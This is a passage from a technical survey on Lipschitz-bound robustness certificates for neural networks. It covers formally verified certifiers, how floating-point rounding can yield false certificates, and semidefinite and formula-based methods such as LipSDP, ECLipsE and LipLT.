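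The square roots have to be upper bounds too. The certifier computes them with Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess $g$ for $\sqrt x$ with the average of $g$ and $x/g$. Starting from 2, the guesses for $\sqrt2$ are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, and they stay above the true value. The method stops when a step improves the guess by less than $10^{-11}$. For the toy network with weights of $10^{-38}$, this early stop gives a Lipschitz bound of about $7\times10^{-12}$, which is roughly $10^{26}$ times too large but still a valid upper bound.

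Dafny's verifier confirms that the computed norms are upper bounds, that the constants for each pair of classes follow from them, and that the final check never certifies an input that is not robust. On networks with ordinary trained weights, the certifier certified slightly fewer test images than the flawed software, 95.74% instead of 95.76% for MNIST and 46.12% instead of 46.42% for CIFAR-10. Power iteration had evidently come close to the true norms in these networks, although this could not be proved from its results.

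This certifier is the clearest case in which computing the norms was the bottleneck. On a laptop, the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST model, 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST, and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Most of the computation is in the first layer, where the certifier forms a matrix with one row and one column per input value. The number of multiplications grows with the cube of the number of input values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and Fashion MNIST images have 784, so the CIFAR-10 computation takes about 60 times as long. Once the norms are available, certifying an image takes about 8 milliseconds, or 80 seconds for all 10,000 test images.

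### Sound norms in floating point

Exact fractions are not the only way to get a sound norm. Rump (2011), in *Verified Bounds for Singular Values, in Particular for the Spectral Norm*, had already shown how to turn an estimate from power iteration into a proven upper bound with floating-point arithmetic. The method increases the estimate slightly, to a number $\alpha$, and then tests whether

$$\alpha^2I-W^\top W$$

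has only positive eigenvalues, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$ is $\|W\|^2$, so a positive result proves that $\|W\|\le\alpha$.

For diag(2, 1), three power steps gave an estimate of 1.997. Increasing it by 0.2% gives $\alpha = 2.001$, and the test matrix is about diag(0.004, 3.004), so the test succeeds. Increasing it by 0.1% gives $\alpha = 1.999$, which makes the first entry negative, so the test fails and we have to try a larger $\alpha$. A poor estimate from power iteration can therefore waste time or give a loose bound, but it cannot give a false bound.

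The test uses a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a symmetric matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose. In exact arithmetic this works only if no eigenvalue is negative. Rump bounds the effect of rounding in advance, so the test succeeds only when the eigenvalues are provably positive. For an $n\times n$ matrix, the whole procedure takes about $\tfrac{14}{3}n^3$ operations, about a fifth as many as twelve ordinary Gram products.

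Murray keeps Gram iteration and makes it fast by computing the matrix products in 64-bit floating point. Each entry of a product is a sum of $p$ terms, and standard error analysis limits how far rounding can change it. For the whole product $A^\top A$, the Frobenius norm of the error is at most about

$$p\cdot2^{-53}\cdot\|A\|_F^2.$$

For sums of 3,072 terms and a matrix rescaled to Frobenius norm 1, this is about $3\times10^{-13}$. Murray divides the error by $r$ and adds it to $\|E\|_F$ in the inequality above, so the result is still an upper bound. Murray also sums the squared entries for each Frobenius norm in 64-bit arithmetic and enlarges the result to cover rounding error. The rest of the calculation uses exact fractions, and the program certifies nothing if a floating-point result is infinite.

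| Model | Exact fractions | 64-bit products with rounding added back |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Fashion MNIST | 20 minutes | 10.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |

The two sets of times come from different laptops, but that explains little of the difference. The new norms agree with those computed with exact fractions to within 4 parts in 100 billion, and for each of the three models, both sets of norms give the same share of certified images to two decimal places.

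Faster arithmetic accounts for only part of the gain on CIFAR-10. Starting from the smaller Gram product, which has 512 rows instead of 3,072, cuts multiplications in the first layer about 140-fold over twelve steps. The same choice would also have sped up the exact-fraction version, perhaps from 19 hours to minutes, so the bottleneck came from that particular implementation.

### The deployed network rounds too

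Even exact norms don't guarantee that the certificate holds for the deployed network, because the proof assumes real-number arithmetic. A deployed network usually runs in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation, so its outputs differ slightly from those in the proof.

We can't account for rounding by using a larger Lipschitz constant. Take a network that only adds 1 to its input, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. 32-bit arithmetic has no number between 1 and $1+2^{-23}$, so any result between them is rounded to one or the other. The inputs $2^{-24}$ and $2^{-24}+2^{-47}$ are neighbouring 32-bit numbers, but the first gives 1 and the second gives $1+2^{-23}$. The outputs are about 17 million times as far apart as the inputs. Rounding can cause a jump of fixed size however close two inputs are, so the network's floating-point execution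 is not a Lipschitz function.

Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors can produce false certificates from exact verifiers, which leave no slack. Lipschitz certificates have slack because they overestimate the network's sensitivity, but Murray tested the verified certifier and found that this slack isn't enough to absorb the rounding errors.

The first search looked for any two inputs that refute a certificate. It started from a test image, crossed into another class, and then closed in on the boundary. For each of the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, Murray collected 30 certified inputs with a differently classified input inside the certified radius. These radii were between $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. They depended on the precision of the arithmetic, reaching up to 0.009 for 16-bit execution and no more than $5\times10^{-15}$ for 64-bit execution.

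A second search tested whether rounding matters at the radii researchers use (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). It covered only certified test images and nearby images with ordinary 8-bit colour values. It found no false certificates for the three naturally trained models.

Murray then tampered with the weights so that rounding errors in the output became about a million times larger, while the network's behaviour in real arithmetic hardly changed. The MNIST model's accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but 24 of these certificates were false. For Fashion MNIST the search found 204 false certificates, and for CIFAR-10 it found 370, or 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples. The tampering did not change the Lipschitz constants,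 so a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot detect the problem.

### The extra error term

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let $\hat m$ be the margin that the network computes in floating point at an input $x$, and $L$ the constant for the pair of classes. The certifier accepts a radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every competing class,

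$$\hat m>L\,\varepsilon+E_x+E_{\text{ball}}.$$

The term $E_x$ bounds how far rounding has moved the margin at $x$. Subtracting it from the computed margin gives a lower bound on the real-arithmetic margin at $x$. Also subtracting $L\varepsilon$ extends the bound to every input within distance $\varepsilon$. The deployed network rounds again at each of those inputs, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the largest error this can cause.

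To compute the two error terms, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer. Let $D_k$ be an upper bound on the rounding error in the output of layer $k$, and $r_k$ an upper bound on the length of that output. The input is exact, so $D_0 = 0$. If we leave out the biases and some much smaller terms,

$$D_k\approx\|W_k\|\,D_{k-1}+(n_k+1)\cdot2^{-24}\cdot\big\|\,|W_k|\,\big\|\,r_{k-1},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $|W_k|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The first part is the earlier error, which the layer can amplify by at most its spectral norm. The second is new rounding error, which grows with the length of the vector entering the layer. A certificate that allows for rounding in the network thus needs upper bounds on two norms per layer. Murray's norm computation covers both, while the exact-fraction times in the table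 above are for $\|W_k\|$ alone. The certifier also has to prove that no intermediate result becomes too large for the number format, because the error formula fails if one does.

The new error is proportional to the length of the input, so the rounding terms matter most when the input vector is long compared with the certified radius. For CIFAR-10, a typical input has length 29.2, which is 207 times the radius of 0.141. In the first layer, the factor $(n_1+1)\cdot2^{-24}$ is about 0.00018, and multiplying it by the input length gives 0.0053. This is only 4% of the radius, but the norm of $|W_1|$ can be much larger than that of $W_1$, every later layer adds its own error, and the final condition includes the total twice. Averaged over the test images, the two rounding terms together are slightly larger than $L\varepsilon$.

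The table shows the effect on certified accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions.

| Model | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | After measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
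| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

Five of the six models lose less than four percentage points, while the CIFAR-10 model loses more than half of its certified accuracy. The 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 model but loses less than one point, so network size does not explain the difference. The EMNIST model's ratio of input length to radius is 35, and its rounding terms average 8% of $L\varepsilon$. Width does have some effect, since the loss in the share of certified inputs rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points when Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer.

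The last column uses measurements made before deployment. Murray runs the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far the 32-bit result at $x$ differs from it just before the last layer. This difference, plus a negligible bound on the 64-bit run's own rounding error, can replace the worst-case estimate at $x$. This alone raises the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.96% to 25.57%. The error can't be measured over all nearby inputs because there are too many. But the 64-bit run also gives the lengths of the vectors inside the network, which are often far below the worst case $r_k$. Adding the most that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ could contribute gives a smaller valid bound and brings the certified accuracy to 27.52%. The extra run raises the time per CIFAR-10 image from 5.7 to 14.3 milliseconds.

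Most of the certificates lost on CIFAR-10 are probably true, since the search at the standard radius found no counterexample for the natural model. They are lost because the rounding bound is conservative. The bound works as intended on the tampered models, where the certifier accepts nothing at the standard radii. The certifier also rejects every counterexample from the earlier search.

When the deployed network runs in 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding error removes no certificates on any of the six models, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier certifies nothing. The unit roundoff in 16-bit arithmetic is $2^{-11}$, so the relative error bound for a sum of 3,072 terms is above 1, and the computed result could be entirely rounding error.

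### What the proofs still assume

Both certifiers rely on a few mathematical facts that the verification software accepts without proof. Tobler and colleagues assume that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm, that $\|M^\top M\| = \|M\|^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Murray, who used the proof checker Rocq, assumes that the spectral norm exists and has nine standard properties. These are textbook results, so they add little risk.

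Dafny verifies the code that Tobler and colleagues run, but Rocq checks only Murray's mathematics. Murray's certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that no tool has verified. Murray developed both the proofs and the code with the help of AI systems. Rocq rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but trust in the Python code depends on Murray's audit and on a comparison with Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. The real-arithmetic part of the Python code reproduces that certifier's results exactly on the three image models.

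Both certifiers also cover only dense ReLU networks, and the one in Dafny does not allow biases. Murray's theory extends to other activations that involve no rounding, and it probably covers convolutional layers with zero padding if sound norms are available for them. It does not yet cover sigmoid activations, skip connections, or normalisation layers that remain separate when the network runs.

Finally, the proof assumes that every floating-point operation rounds to the nearest available number. Real systems may merge operations or use special hardware that rounds differently. Murray found that TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, violates the assumption by replacing extremely small 32-bit results with zero, and therefore ran the experiments without TensorFlow. A modified error bound allows for this behaviour with almost no drawback, but Rocq has not checked that part of the proof.

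## What do tighter global bounds gain, and what do they cost?

The norm product uses only the largest possible stretch of each layer and ignores the direction in which that stretch occurs. A tighter bound that still holds for every input must track directions from one layer to the next. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known method of this kind. Most later methods either solve the same problem faster or accept an approximate solution.

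### From slopes to a matrix inequality

Take two inputs that differ by a vector $\Delta$. Let $v_i$ be the resulting difference in the number that enters neuron $i$, and $h_i$ the difference in what leaves it. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so $h_i = s\,v_i$ for some $s$ in that range, and therefore

$$h_i\,(v_i-h_i)=s(1-s)\,v_i^2\ge0.$$

LipSDP uses no other fact about the activation, so it also covers sigmoid and tanh. As Syed and Hu point out, the norm product relies only on the weaker fact that $|h_i|\le|v_i|$, which would still hold if the slope could be −1.

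In a network with one hidden layer, $v = W_1\Delta$ and the outputs differ by $W_2h$. We want the smallest $\rho$ for which $\|W_2h\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta\|^2$ always holds, because $\sqrt\rho$ is then a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Multiply each neuron's inequality by a number $\lambda_i\ge0$, its multiplier, and add them up. The sum is never negative for a difference that the network can produce, so it is enough to show that

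$$\rho\|\Delta\|^2-\|W_2h\|^2-2\sum_i\lambda_i h_i(v_i-h_i)\ge0$$

for all vectors $\Delta$ and $h$, whether the network can produce them or not. The left side is a quadratic expression in the entries of $\Delta$ and $h$. With $\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, its matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W_1&2\Lambda-W_2^\top W_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The expression is never negative exactly when $P$ has no negative eigenvalue, that is, when $P$ is positive semidefinite. LipSDP minimises $\rho$ over the multipliers. This is a semidefinite programme, meaning that the objective is linear and a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must be positive semidefinite. Every local minimum of such a problem is also global, and standard software solves it to high accuracy in polynomial time.

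For a small example, take the first two matrices of the alternating network from earlier, $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,3)$. The norm product is 9, but no input difference grows by more than a factor of 3. Here $P$ separates into two blocks,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho&-3\lambda_1\\-3\lambda_1&2\lambda_1-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}\rho&-\lambda_2\\-\lambda_2&2\lambda_2-9\end{pmatrix}.$$

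They are positive semidefinite when their diagonal entries and determinants are not negative, which requires

$$\rho\ge\frac{9\lambda_1^2}{2\lambda_1-1}\quad\text{and}\quad\rho\ge\frac{\lambda_2^2}{2\lambda_2-9}.$$

The right-hand sides are smallest at $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=9$, where both equal 9. The bound is $\sqrt9=3$, which is exact.

Fazlyab and colleagues call the version with one multiplier per neuron LipSDP-Neuron. They also propose LipSDP-Layer, a variant that takes less computation, in which all neurons of a layer share one multiplier. In the example, the best shared value is $\lambda=5$, which gives $\rho=25$ and a bound of 5.

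For a deeper network the same argument adds one row and one column of blocks per layer. With two hidden layers the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&0\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&-W_2^\top\Lambda_2\\0&-\Lambda_2W_2&2\Lambda_2-W_3^\top W_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the full ten-layer alternating network, where the norm product is 59,049, LipSDP-Neuron gives the true constant of 243.

Any $\rho$ and non-negative multipliers that make the matrix positive semidefinite prove that $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound, even if the multipliers aren't optimal. We can therefore handle a solver's rounding errors by taking its multipliers, raising $\rho$ slightly, and checking the result with the same kind of Cholesky test that Rump uses for a single matrix.

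### Why the cost grows so fast

The matrix has a row for every input value and every hidden neuron, and the programme has an unknown for every neuron. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) estimates that solving a programme with $a$ matrix rows and $b$ unknowns takes on the order of $a^3+a^2b^2$ operations. Both $a$ and $b$ grow with the network, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of operations by up to sixteen.

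Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP on networks with one hidden layer, using a nine-core processor. LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds for 500 neurons, 28 seconds for 1,000, 201 seconds for 2,000 and 735 seconds for 3,000. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons. The convolutional layer in the earlier example has 65,536 outputs. If the time grew with the fourth power of the number of neurons, LipSDP-Neuron would need about five years for that layer.

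Memory limits the size of network that LipSDP can handle. Pauli and colleagues tried it on small convolutional networks with 14×14 images, using a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. It ran out of memory on all but the smallest network, which had two layers of eight channels.

### A variant that turned out to be wrong

The 2019 paper also describes a third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds an inequality for every pair of neurons. It was meant to be the most accurate. The idea was that all neurons apply the same function, so the difference between two neurons should obey the slope condition too:

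$$(h_i-h_j)\big((v_i-v_j)-(h_i-h_j)\big)\ge0.$$

This is false. Suppose the input of one ReLU neuron rises from 0 to 1 while the input of another rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0, so the left side is $1\cdot(0-1)=-1$. The slope condition applies to two points on the same curve, but here the neurons start from different points.

The error can make the bound arbitrarily small. For the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, LipSDP-Neuron gives the correct Lipschitz constant, 1, but the version with pairs would allow any positive number as a bound. A certificate based on that bound could have an arbitrarily large radius.

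*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) notes that a group led by Patricia Pauli published a counterexample in 2021, and that in general only the version without pairs certifies a Lipschitz constant. Later work has adopted this restriction. For example, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the theorem for diagonal multiplier matrices and points out the difference from the original. The tighter numbers that the 2019 and 2022 papers report for versions with pairs are not valid bounds.

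### Breaking the problem into smaller ones

To handle deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split them into blocks of consecutive layers, run LipSDP on each block, and multiply the resulting bounds. With blocks of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron took 708 seconds on a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each. The blocks are independent, so several computers can share the work.

Multiplying the blocks' bounds reintroduces the weakness of the norm product at every cut. If we cut the ten-layer alternating network in half, each half triples one coordinate three times and has a constant of 27. That coordinate is different in each half, so the product of the two constants, 729, is three times the true constant.

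We can avoid this loss by passing more than one number across each cut. Most blocks of the large matrix are zero, because a layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xue and colleagues use this pattern, known as chordal sparsity, to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, each covering two neighbouring layers, so their method, Chordal-LipSDP, gives the same bound as LipSDP. In tests on random networks with up to 50 layers of 50 neurons, it was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers, but not necessarily faster at ten or fewer, and it used more memory.

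Pauli and colleagues reach an equivalent decomposition that is easier to interpret. Instead of measuring the difference $h$ after layer $k$ by its Euclidean length, they measure it by $h^\top M_kh$, where the solver chooses the matrix $M_k$. In a slightly rescaled form, the measure starts as the ordinary squared length, with $M_0=I$, and each hidden layer must satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix}M_{k-1}&-W_k^\top\Lambda_k\\-\Lambda_kW_k&2\Lambda_k-M_k\end{pmatrix}\ \text{positive semidefinite.}$$

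This guarantees that the layer never increases the measure. The squared Lipschitz bound is then the largest eigenvalue of $W_nM_{n-1}^{-1}W_n^\top$, where $W_n$ is the last weight matrix.

If every $M_k$ has to be a multiple of the identity matrix, the best bound is exactly the norm product, so the whole gain comes from letting $M_k$ weight directions differently. In the two-layer example, the best choice is $M_1=\mathrm{diag}(1/9,1)$, which reflects that the first layer can triple the first coordinate but not the second. The norm product uses $M_1=\mathrm{diag}(1/9,1/9)$, as if the layer could triple both coordinates.

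Pauli and colleagues prove that this layer-by-layer form gives bounds as tight as LipSDP's for dense networks. In their timings, LipSDP was faster for networks of up to about eight layers, and the layer-by-layer form was faster for deeper ones. For a 32-layer network, grouping four or eight layers into each inequality was fastest.

The GLipSDP method also covers convolutions, pooling and skip connections. It treats a convolution as a filter sliding over an unlimited image, so the inequalities grow with the number of channels and the kernel size rather than the image size. But the bound is looser because it has to hold for unlimited images and use the same measure at every position.

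The gain is clearest for a dense 18-layer network with skip connections, trained on MNIST. The norm product gave a bound of 26.0, and GLipSDP gave 13.6 in 229 seconds. A search for steep slopes found 13.3, so the GLipSDP bound is at most about 2% too high. Three other methods, two of which split the network into blocks, gave bounds between 18.6 and 24.9. For the convolutional 18-layer network mentioned earlier, GLipSDP reduced the bound from 343 to 101, but the steepest slope found was 15.3.

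### One layer at a time

Even with smaller constraints, the solver still has to choose all the multipliers together. ECLipsE, Xu and Sivaranjani's method, instead works forward through the network and fixes the multipliers one layer at a time. At each layer, it minimises the largest possible amplification up to the next weight matrix without accounting for later layers, so its choice may be slightly worse than the joint optimum. The computation grows only linearly with depth, but with the fourth power of the width.

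ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer and a formula instead of a solver. Starting from $M=I$, it computes at each hidden layer

$$\Gamma=WM^{-1}W^\top,\qquad \lambda=\frac1{\|\Gamma\|},\qquad M_{\text{new}}=2\lambda I-\lambda^2\,\Gamma.$$

In the two-layer example, $\Gamma$ is diag(9, 1), so $\lambda=1/9$ and the new measure is diag(1/9, 17/81), where the norm product has only diag(1/9, 1/9). This lowers the final bound from 9 to 6.5. The new bound never exceeds the norm product, because $M_{\text{new}}$ is always at least $\lambda I$.

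Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random networks with four inputs and one output, using a laptop and a limit of 15 minutes per network. Dashes mark networks too large for LipSDP to finish within this limit.

| Layers × neurons | Norm product | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 4.14 | 3.41 (89 s) | 3.77 (34 s) | 3.41 (18 s) | 3.78 (0.02 s) |
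| 20 × 100 | 0.346 | 0.276 (789 s) | 0.310 (210 s) | 0.276 (36 s) | 0.310 (0.07 s) |
| 50 × 20 | 49.7 | 18.9 (83 s) | 30.8 (24 s) | 19.0 (17 s) | 30.9 (0.006 s) |
| 50 × 40 | 261 | 137.0 (499 s) | 190.5 (216 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 191.7 (0.04 s) |
| 100 × 100 | 95.3 | – | – | 57.7 (189 s) | 74.6 (0.19 s) |

Fixing the multipliers one layer at a time loses almost no accuracy here, but sharing one multiplier within each layer loses much more. In the network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, sharing loses more than 40% of the reduction that LipSDP-Neuron achieves.

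All the reductions are modest, and they shrink as the networks get wider. At 50 layers, the ECLipsE bound is 38% of the norm product for 20 neurons per layer, 72% for 100 and 77% for 200. At 1,000 neurons per layer, only ECLipsE-Fast finished. It took 15.6 seconds, and its bound was 91% of the norm product.

These percentages depend heavily on how the weights were generated. Pauli and colleagues also tested random dense networks with 32 neurons per layer and weights scaled so that the norm product was 1. Beyond eight layers, the LipSDP bounds were close to zero. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the bound for 50 layers of 100 neurons was only 28% below the norm product, an average reduction of less than 1% per layer. Such a small reduction would be surprising if the directions that each layer stretches most were unrelated, so the matrices may share a preferred direction.

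First-order solvers instead rewrite LipSDP in an equivalent form that gradient methods can handle on a GPU. The exact minimum is unchanged, but the solvers are not guaranteed to get near it in a reasonable time. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran one of them, LipDiff, on two data-centre GPUs, its bound was 1.7 times the norm product for 20 layers of 80 neurons and 2.6 million times the norm product for 50 layers of 40 neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani developed a competing method, and better settings might have improved LipDiff's results. Even so, stopping a solver early can give a much worse bound than the norm product, which takes a fraction of a second to compute.

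### Better formulas

Syed and Hu show that ECLipsE-Fast is one of many formulas that satisfy the LipSDP inequality. The simplest alternative uses $\lambda=c/\|\Gamma\|$ with any $c$ between 0 and 2. In the two-layer example, $c=1.8$ lowers the bound from 6.5 to 5, the lowest that a shared multiplier can achieve. Another formula, ECLipsE-GC, gives each neuron its own multiplier and replaces $\|\Gamma\|$ with the sum of absolute values in that neuron's row of $\Gamma$. It needs no spectral norms for the hidden layers, and in the example it gives the exact constant, 3, because $\Gamma$ is diagonal.

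None of these formulas always gives the smallest bound. For a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast gave 18.8, ECLipsE-GC 18.2, and a formula that treats the diagonal of $\Gamma$ separately 17.3. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bound of the formulas, 67.6. This appears to be the network in the last row of the table, since ECLipsE-Fast gives 74.57 in both papers. The norm product in that row is 95.3, and the slower ECLipsE gives 57.7. Syed and Hu recommend computing several of the bounds, with a search over $c$, and keeping the smallest, which is valid because every formula gives a valid upper bound.

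LipLT takes a different approach, which Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, call loop transformation. It splits ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)=v/2+|v|/2$. The slope of the remainder lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/2. Without biases, a network with one hidden layer becomes

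$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)=\tfrac12W_2W_1x+\tfrac12W_2|W_1x|,$$

and its Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so it accounts for misaligned directions. The second term is half the norm product. The bound therefore never exceeds the norm product, but with one hidden layer it is always at least half of it. In the two-layer example, the bound is $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot9=6$.

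The improvement over the norm product grows with the number of layers. Making the same substitution at every layer of the ten-layer alternating network gives a bound of about 3,200, far below the norm product of 59,049 but still 13 times the true constant. The calculation needs only the spectral norms of weight matrices and of products of neighbouring matrices, so it can be used on much larger networks than LipSDP can.

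LipLT can give a tighter bound than a semidefinite method that has to split the network. For the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, Pauli and colleagues report a norm product of 2,057. GLipSDP ran out of memory on the whole network. When they applied it to blocks of layers, it took seven and a half hours and gave a bound of 1,273, while LipLT gave 787.

Neither bound is small enough for a useful certificate. With a margin of 3, the general formula gives a radius of 0.0010 from the norm product and 0.0027 from LipLT, both far below the usual test radius of 0.141. Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because a search found a slope of 31.1 in this network, so the formula can give a radius of at most 0.068.

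### The methods side by side

The table gives network sizes as layers × neurons per layer. The last column shows each bound divided by the norm product of the same network. If that network differs from the one in the third column, it appears in brackets.

| Method | Guarantee | Large network tried | Time | Bound ÷ norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | any activation with constant 1 | 50 × 50 | under 0.1 s | 1 |
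| LipSDP-Neuron | slopes from 0 to 1 | 1 × 3,000 | 735 s | 0.53 (50 × 40) |
| LipSDP-Layer | slopes from 0 to 1 | 1 × 3,000 | 473 s | 0.73 (50 × 40) |
| LipSDP-Neuron in blocks | slopes from 0 to 1 | 500 × 100 | 708 s | 0.76 (50 × 150) |
| Chordal-LipSDP | same bound as LipSDP-Neuron | 50 × 50 | less than LipSDP if deep | 0.53 (50 × 40) |
| GLipSDP in blocks | also covers pooling and skip connections | 8-layer CIFAR-10 network | 26,857 s | 0.62 |
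| ECLipsE | never above norm product | 50 × 200 | 1,387 s | 0.77 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | never above norm product | 50 × 1,000 | 15.6 s | 0.91 |
| ECLipsE-GC | slopes from 0 to 1 | 100 × 160 | less than ECLipsE-Fast | 0.71 (100 × 100) |
| LipDiff | may be far above norm product | 75 × 80 | 532 s on two GPUs | 19 |
| LipLT | never above norm product | 8-layer CIFAR-10 network | no solver needed | 0.38 |

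The times come from different computers and the ratios from different networks, so only large differences mean much. The value for Chordal-LipSDP follows from its equivalence to LipSDP-Neuron.

The most recent work uses these bounds as components of larger proofs. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, study control systems in which a network's output affects its own later inputs. A full semidefinite analysis grows with the total number of neurons. A common shortcut summarises the network by its Lipschitz bound alone, which discards information about how the network and the controlled system interact. Their method summarises most of the network but keeps some of its structure, so the size of the final matrix inequality depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the depth. Using the Lipschitz bound alone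 is a special case of their method. The method addresses the stability of controllers and does not produce larger certified radii for image classifiers.

### What slopes cannot reveal

LipSDP still can't rule out activation patterns that never occur. It therefore returns 2 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1, and a faster solver would return the same value.

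The norm of the matrix $W_n\cdots W_1$ limits how much a method of this kind can gain on a given network. A bound based only on slopes between 0 and 1 must allow for a slope of 1 everywhere, which turns the network into this matrix, so the bound cannot be smaller than the matrix's norm. Power iteration estimates this norm quickly. If the estimate is close to the norm product, LipSDP and its successors cannot help much.

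Fazlyab and colleagues used the same quantity in 2019 as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, but for ReLU networks it can exceed that constant, as it does for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They found that LipSDP came close to this quantity on five-layer MNIST networks and concluded that their bounds nearly matched the true constants. The result shows that LipSDP came close to the best that any slope-based method can do on these networks, but the true constants may be lower.

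### Perturbations measured by the largest change

Some certificates limit the largest change in any one input value instead of the Euclidean distance. A layer's norm is then easy to compute if we measure the output in the same way, but hard if we measure the output by its Euclidean length. With Euclidean length, the norm is the largest value of $\|Wz\|$ over all vectors $z$ whose entries are 1 or −1. Maximizing over these vectors, which are the corners of a cube, is the same kind of problem that makes computing the exact Lipschitz constant NP-hard.

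We can use a Euclidean bound for perturbations that change each of the $n$ input values by at most $\varepsilon$. The Euclidean length of such a perturbation is at most $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, so we multiply the LipSDP bound by $\sqrt n$. For a CIFAR-10 image this factor is about 55, which makes most certificates useless.

Xue and colleagues list two more direct approaches, both from 2020. LiPopt treats the Lipschitz constant as the maximum of a polynomial and computes upper bounds for both ways of measuring perturbations, although LipSDP gave tighter bounds for Euclidean distance in tests. Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact constant for the largest-change measure with mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU neuron's state by a variable that is 0 or 1. The method can exclude activation patterns that never occur, but the number of combinations to consider can double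 with each added neuron.

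## What is gained by bounding sensitivity only near one input?

A global Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. For a photo classifier, most of that space is noise that no camera would produce, but if the network is steep there, every certified radius shrinks. To certify one photograph, we only need to know how steep the network is in the ball of allowed perturbations around it. A bound on the slope within this ball is called a local Lipschitz bound. It supports the same margin argument as a global bound, because the straight line from the photograph to any point in the ball stays inside the ball.

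A local bound holds only inside the ball for which it was computed, so we first fix the radius $\varepsilon$, then bound the slopes in that ball by $L_{\text{local}}$ and check whether the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,L_{\text{local}}\,\varepsilon$. A larger radius needs a new calculation and often gives a larger bound, because more neurons can switch on or off.

### Removing neurons that cannot change

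*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made such a bound efficient enough to use during training. The method first finds the range of values that can enter each neuron. In the first layer, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes a neuron's input by at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of the neuron's row in $W_1$. Interval arithmetic then carries the ranges through later layers. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the spectral norms of the earlier layers and the length of the neuron's row gives another valid range, and we can keep whichever limits are tighter.

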